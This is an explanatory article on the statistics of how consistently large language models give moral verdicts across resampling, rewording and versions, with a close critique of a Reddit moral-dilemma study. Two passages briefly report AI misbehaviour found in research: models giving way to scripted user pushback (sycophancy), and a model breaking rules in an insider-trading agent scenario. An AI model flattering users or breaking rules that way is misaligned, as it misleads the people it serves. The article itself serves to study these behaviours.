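To estimate D, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) collects K answers to each of two prompts and compares every answer in one set with every answer in the other, giving K² pairs. A researcher can estimate the resampling rates by comparing different answers within each set. Pairing each answer with itself as well would understate the rate by a tenth if there were ten answers per set. With the same number of answers, squaring the difference between the two observed shares would give too high a result on average, because chance would raise it from 9% to 12.3%.

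The identity also holds for averages over many dilemmas. If a paraphrase raises the probability of "permissible" by 30 points on half of the dilemmas and lowers it by 30 points on the rest, the overall share of "permissible" answers stays the same, but the excess disagreement is still 9%. For questions with more than two possible verdicts, the squared term becomes half the sum of the squared differences in each verdict's probability.

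*Exact on Paper* (2026) shows how much a baseline can change a conclusion. It measures how often technical shortcuts for running a model change whether its answer is correct. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers changed 7.13% of results on a set of mathematics problems and 2.57% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But just sending the same requests in a different order changed about 6.1% of the mathematics results and 0.4% of the MMLU results. Subtracting this baseline leaves about 1 point for mathematics and 2.2 points for MMLU, so the shortcut had more effect on MMLU, even though fewer MMLU results changed overall.

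The contrast is larger in Huang's moral dilemmas. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed only 1.2% of its answers to identical prompts after two weeks. Huang also asked it whether it approved of an act and, separately, whether it opposed the act, with "yes" printed as the first option. The probability that its answer favoured the act differed by an average of 91 percentage points between the two questions. Huang attributes 70 of these points to the answer word ("yes" or "no") and 21 to its printed position.

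Because the average of a squared quantity is never smaller than the square of its average, the identity implies that verdicts from the two questions disagreed at least 0.91² = 83% of the time. Not all of this disagreement is contradiction, since some replies were unreadable and a double "no" may express neutrality. Even so, the same model looks almost perfectly stable on identical prompts and highly unstable when the question is reversed.

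### What counts as a change

Researchers also count disagreement in different ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines the mismatch rate as how often the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across paraphrases, and the non-determinism rate as the share of questions where at least two paraphrases get different answers.

Suppose a model says "permissible" 90% of the time whatever the wording. Two of its answers will disagree 18% of the time. With five paraphrases, the mismatch rate is 11% and the non-determinism rate is 41%. With ten paraphrases, the non-determinism rate rises to 65%, although the model hasn't changed. Rates that count any disagreement are therefore comparable only when they are based on the same number of answers.

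### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

Mismatched counts affect one of the main findings of *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva. They used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The posts date from January to March 2025, which made it less likely that the models had seen them in training. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged the posts at a temperature of 0.4. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that the post gave too little information.

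Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then altered the posts:

- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather.
- Viewpoint changes retold the post in the first person without forum slang, or in the third person as a story about "the main person".
- Persuasion cues added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

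The researchers also changed the instructions while keeping the post the same. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system prompt, or removed them so that the model saw only the post. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
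| Persuasion cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint changes | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

Changes to the instructions seem to matter at least as much as changes to the story. But the figures for instructions come from only 100 posts, which the researchers chose so that GPT-4.1's first verdicts were spread evenly over the four verdicts that assign or deny fault. This made the sample harder than the full set, because verdicts blaming only the other party were the most stable, and they made up about a quarter of the verdicts in the sample but 55.6% in the full set.

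The researchers report that 40.5% of verdicts blaming only the other party changed at least once across the original and three altered sets of instructions, compared with about 80% of the others. At those rates, with the same model and instructions, about 71% of verdicts would change in a sample where a quarter blamed only the other party, and about 58% would change in a sample with the full set's share of such verdicts.

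The 55% for posts without instructions also includes scorer error. The models replied with free-form advice, which another model classified. In a check on 59 replies, the classifier agreed with one human rater on 47.5% and with the other on 55.9%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 67.8%. The classifier found no verdict in 40% of the replies, while the raters found none in 15–19%. Agreement was much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so a count based only on that distinction would have been more trustworthy.

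Changing the viewpoint also changed the instructions and answer labels, because each format had its own. On the forum, "Not the Asshole" means that the other party is to blame. One first-person template defines the corresponding label only as the main poster not being in the wrong, which would also fit a case where nobody is to blame. Some of the 24.3% may therefore come from the labels. Persuasion cues differ from both kinds of rewording because they add information. If most of the narrator's friends think she overreacted, a model could reasonably take that into account.

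Some changes in verdict also matter more than others. When a model moves from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone, the narrator is still at fault. Across all the edits to the posts, 12.4% of verdicts changed, and in 58% of those changes the model switched between blaming the narrator and not blaming them. Counting only those switches would lower the rate of change to about 7%.

### Do surface edits matter?

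Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the models' own noise. They asked each model about every original post three times and used the share of posts that did not get three identical verdicts as the noise floor. This share ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. The average effect of surface edits was 7.5%, which is within that range.

However, three answers have more chances to differ than two. If a model gives one of two verdicts with probability p, three draws fail to match with probability

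1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p),

which is one and a half times the pairwise rate of 2p(1 − p). There were five possible verdicts in this study, but the factor is still close to 1.5 because three different verdicts on one post were rare. The researchers excluded only 40 posts for that reason.

The edited posts also did not go through a comparison between single draws. The researchers compared the verdict on each edited post with the majority of the three verdicts on the original. A majority is less noisy than a single draw. With two possible verdicts, another draw on the unedited post would differ from the majority of three with probability

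p(1 − p) × (1 + 4p(1 − p)).

Depending on p, this is between one third and two thirds of the published floor. The table applies that range to each model.

| Model | Verdicts changed by surface edits | Published noise floor | Floor matching the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
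| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |

Surface edits change the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often than even the published noise floor. With the matching floor, the same is true of Qwen2.5 72B, and only DeepSeek V3's changes could all be noise. Each model judged almost 9,000 edited posts, so the sampling error in these rates is at most about half a percentage point. Comparing an average with a range hid this effect, because the models with the least noise changed almost as many verdicts as the others.

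That doesn't prove that the models responded to irrelevant details. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts of all kinds and agreed that each preserved the core conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19% of them and the other in 8%. One edit removed a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight from a discussion of body image, where those details may well have been relevant.

The surface edits can in turn serve as a baseline for the viewpoint changes, which altered verdicts more often, by 10 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. But a viewpoint change rewrites the whole post, while a surface edit changes one sentence or detail. A better baseline would be a full paraphrase that kept the original viewpoint, instructions and labels.

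*Compared to What?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for targeted changes to a prompt. Fourteen effects were statistically significant when the researchers compared answers to the altered prompt with repeated answers to the original. Twelve of them were no longer significant when the baseline was ordinary paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, and the structure of the paraphrase test made it more demanding, so the choice of baseline may explain only part of the drop. Still, a change can have a real effect that is no larger than that of an ordinary paraphrase.

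### Why ambiguous dilemmas change more often

In the Reddit study, posts whose verdicts varied more between repeated runs were also more likely to get a different verdict after an edit, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49 depending on the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that edits push ambiguous cases toward one verdict or another. They measured the variation and the changes on separate runs, but the correlation would appear even if edits had no effect. If a model gives one verdict on a post in 60% of runs and another in 40%, two runs will differ 48% of the time even without an edit.

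Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, have better evidence that close cases are easier to shift. They gave eleven models a question, an answer the model had committed to, and scripted pushback from a user. For each case they ran a matched control without the pushback, to separate its effect from noise. The effects were several times larger when a model was nearly undecided. But where the total effect was greatest, questions on which the model was certain still contributed about half of it, so researchers can't ignore them.

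### Dividing the variation among its sources

The identity above compares two conditions at a time, whereas generalisability theory covers all the sources of variation in one analysis. With "permissible" coded as 1 and "not permissible" as 0, each answer is modelled as an overall average plus the effects of the dilemma, wording, session, version and draw, and interactions between them. For example, a wording might favour "permissible" on one dilemma and "not permissible" on another. If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the answers.

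Suppose a model and its successors have the variances below. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that no wording or version favours "permissible" overall, but each moves the verdict in different directions on different dilemmas.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Dilemmas | 0.15 |
| Wordings | 0.03 |
| Sessions | 0 |
| Versions | 0.03 |
| Draws | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.25 |

When two answers concern the same dilemma, everything they share cancels out. Their disagreement rate is twice the sum of the variances that differ between them:

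- Resampling: 2 × 0.04 = 8%
- Rewording: 2 × (0.03 + 0.04) = 14%
- A newer version: 2 × (0.03 + 0.04) = 14%
- Rewording and a newer version together: 2 × (0.03 + 0.03 + 0.04) = 20%

The same answers can give different figures for the reliability of a single answer, depending on which of these variances count as error. For a ranking of the dilemmas in one wording and one version, only the variance between draws counts as error, and the reliability is 0.21/0.25 = 0.84. For a ranking that should hold across wordings and versions, the variance from those sources counts as error too, and the reliability falls to 0.15/0.25 = 0.60.

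A study could estimate these variances by putting 40 dilemmas in five wordings to two versions on four days, with three draws each time. Crossing all of these gives 4,800 answers. The wordings should be templates that fit every dilemma, such as "Is it permissible?" and "Is it acceptable?". If every dilemma had its own paraphrases, the researcher could not tell a general effect of wording from one peculiar to a dilemma. The calculation runs from the smallest unit upwards:

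1. The spread among the three answers given under identical conditions estimates the variance from draws.
2. The spread between days, for the same dilemma, wording and version, estimates the variance from sessions. Each day's average of three draws still contains a third of the draw variance, so the researcher subtracts that amount.
3. The spread between wordings and between versions, after similar subtractions, estimates their variances.
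4. The remaining spread between dilemmas estimates the differences in how the model judges them.

In practice, statistical software estimates all the variances together. For a fixed model snapshot, the variance from sessions should be close to zero. A larger value would point to causes such as a silent update, which Lin lists as the model equivalents of mood and fatigue in people.

Two versions are too few to estimate a variance well, and the company didn't pick them at random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats models as fixed because researchers usually select them on purpose and don't want to generalise to a population of models. In the design above, it would be safer to report the difference between the two versions directly and use the variance analysis only for wordings, sessions and draws.

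### Where more answers help

Once the variances are known, a researcher can calculate the precision of designs that nobody has run yet. Messing gives a general formula for this. For one version and one temperature, and leaving out sessions, it reduces to

variance of the average = D/N + W/V + DW/(N × V) + R/(N × V × n).

N is the number of dilemmas, V the number of wordings and n the number of draws for each combination of dilemma and wording. D, W and R are the variances from dilemmas, wordings and draws, and DW is the variance from wordings that affect different dilemmas differently. Extra draws reduce only the last term. Extra dilemmas reduce every term except W/V, so adding them to a study with one wording can make it look more precise without reducing the effect of that wording.

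Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a benchmark in which AI judges decide whether a model's replies are safe. In 141 cases, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and judges' disagreements about particular cases accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording and repeated calls contributed less than 0.5% each. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many calls. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would require 120 times as many calls and reduce the error by only another 5%.

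Those small shares describe an average over many cases. Messing notes that repeated calls produce considerable variance in a single case, but that this variance almost vanishes when the researcher divides it by the total number of answers. Someone who asks a chatbot one moral question gets one answer to one wording, so the variation doesn't average out.

The shares of variance explained by prompts and by repeated sampling also depend on what the researcher scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of ideas but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Repeated sampling explained 11% and 34%, respectively. Figures from creative tasks or safety benchmarks are therefore poor estimates of the shares for moral verdicts.

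For moral dilemmas, Huang provides part of such an analysis. Models rated each act and its alternative in 24 equivalent forms that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. Across 23 combinations of models and reasoning settings, the share of variance that came from the dilemmas was between 0.79 and 0.97. This share measures how well one form preserves the order of the dilemmas. After Huang subtracted sampling noise, a model's position on a dilemma still typically varied by 0.14 between forms, on a scale from −1 to 1. The shares were high partly because the models' positions on the chosen dilemmas covered the whole scale. If a model had judged the dilemmas more alike, the same variation between forms would have given a lower share.

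### Correlations and disagreement rates

Human retest figures are often correlations, while figures for models are usually rates of agreement. In the dilemma study, people's ratings a week apart correlated at 0.66 on average. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times on 96.1% of the Reddit posts. These two figures measure different properties, so comparing them doesn't show that the model is more reliable than people.

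Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, define reliability as a measurement's ability to distinguish between individuals, and agreement as the degree to which scores are identical. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, express reliability as an intraclass correlation, a coefficient closely related to the ordinary correlation between two rounds:

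ICC = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + error variance + variance between sessions).

The variance between sessions here comes from shifts that affect the whole group. If this variance is zero and the error variance is 1, a group whose members differ with a variance of 2 has a reliability of 0.67. A more uniform group with a variance of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.33, although its members answer just as consistently. A single model has no variance between individuals, so the formula does not apply to it.

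Two rounds of answers can agree 96% of the time and have almost any correlation. Suppose three groups of 100 people answer a yes-or-no dilemma twice, and in each group two people switch from yes to no and two from no to yes.

| Yes both times | No both times | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 96% | 0.92 |
| 95 | 1 | 96% | 0.31 |
| 96 | 0 | 96% | −0.02 |

Converting a correlation into a reversal rate requires assumptions about how views are distributed. If ratings followed a normal distribution and people were evenly divided, a correlation of 0.66 would mean 27% of them switched sides between rounds. In the actual study, where people were not evenly divided on every dilemma and could choose a neutral midpoint, 14% of judgments were reversed.

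A model's agreement rate similarly depends on which dilemmas it is given. Suppose a model fails to give three identical verdicts on 1% of easy dilemmas and 30% of hard ones. If 90% of the dilemmas are easy, it fails on 3.9% overall, the same rate as GPT-4.1 on the Reddit posts. If half are easy, it fails on 15.5%. We can't infer from either figure how often it would fail on sacrificial dilemmas.

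DeepSeek V3.1 appeared stable in one experiment and unstable in another. Without reasoning, it gave matching verdicts on all ten of Madur's pairs of reworded dilemmas. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), rewording a single scenario about insider trading changed how often it broke the rules by as much as 49.5 percentage points. The experiments differed in more than their dilemmas, since the second used a temperature of 0.7 and measured an agent's actions instead of verdicts. Still, a test of ten easy pairs can miss a sensitivity to wording that appears in a single close case.

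### A like-for-like comparison

Researchers comparing people with a model should first decide what kind of measure they need. In *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, most of a panel of health measurement experts agreed that the research question should specify the version of the instrument, the parts of the measurement that will be repeated, and whether the measure will be relative, such as a correlation, or absolute, such as the percentage of identical answers. An absolute measure is the practical choice for a single model, so the human results have to be reported as an absolute measure too.

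Besides matching the dilemmas and answer options, the researcher should report results for each dilemma separately, because an average can hide that the model and people change their answers on different dilemmas. Each recorded answer from the model should be a single draw, not the majority of three draws.

To study the effect of wording, the researcher could randomly assign people to three groups and have each group answer twice, a week apart. The first group would get wording A both times, the second would get wording B both times, and the third would get one wording in each round, with half starting from A. The model would answer each of these three combinations many times, in fresh sessions. For both people and the model, subtracting the average disagreement in the first two combinations from that in the third shows how much disagreement the change in wording added.

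This works for people only if memory affects all three groups equally, which is doubtful because people recognise a question more easily when it is repeated in the same words.

Suppose people disagree with their earlier answers 14% of the time when the wording stays the same and 18% when it changes, while the model does so 2% and 8% of the time. Rewording adds 4 percentage points for people and 6 for the model. By the identity, those correspond to typical shifts in probability of about 20 and 24 percentage points. The model is less noisy than the people in this example, but the wording affects it slightly more. Comparing only 18% with 8% would suggest the opposite about the effect of wording, because those figures also include the noise.
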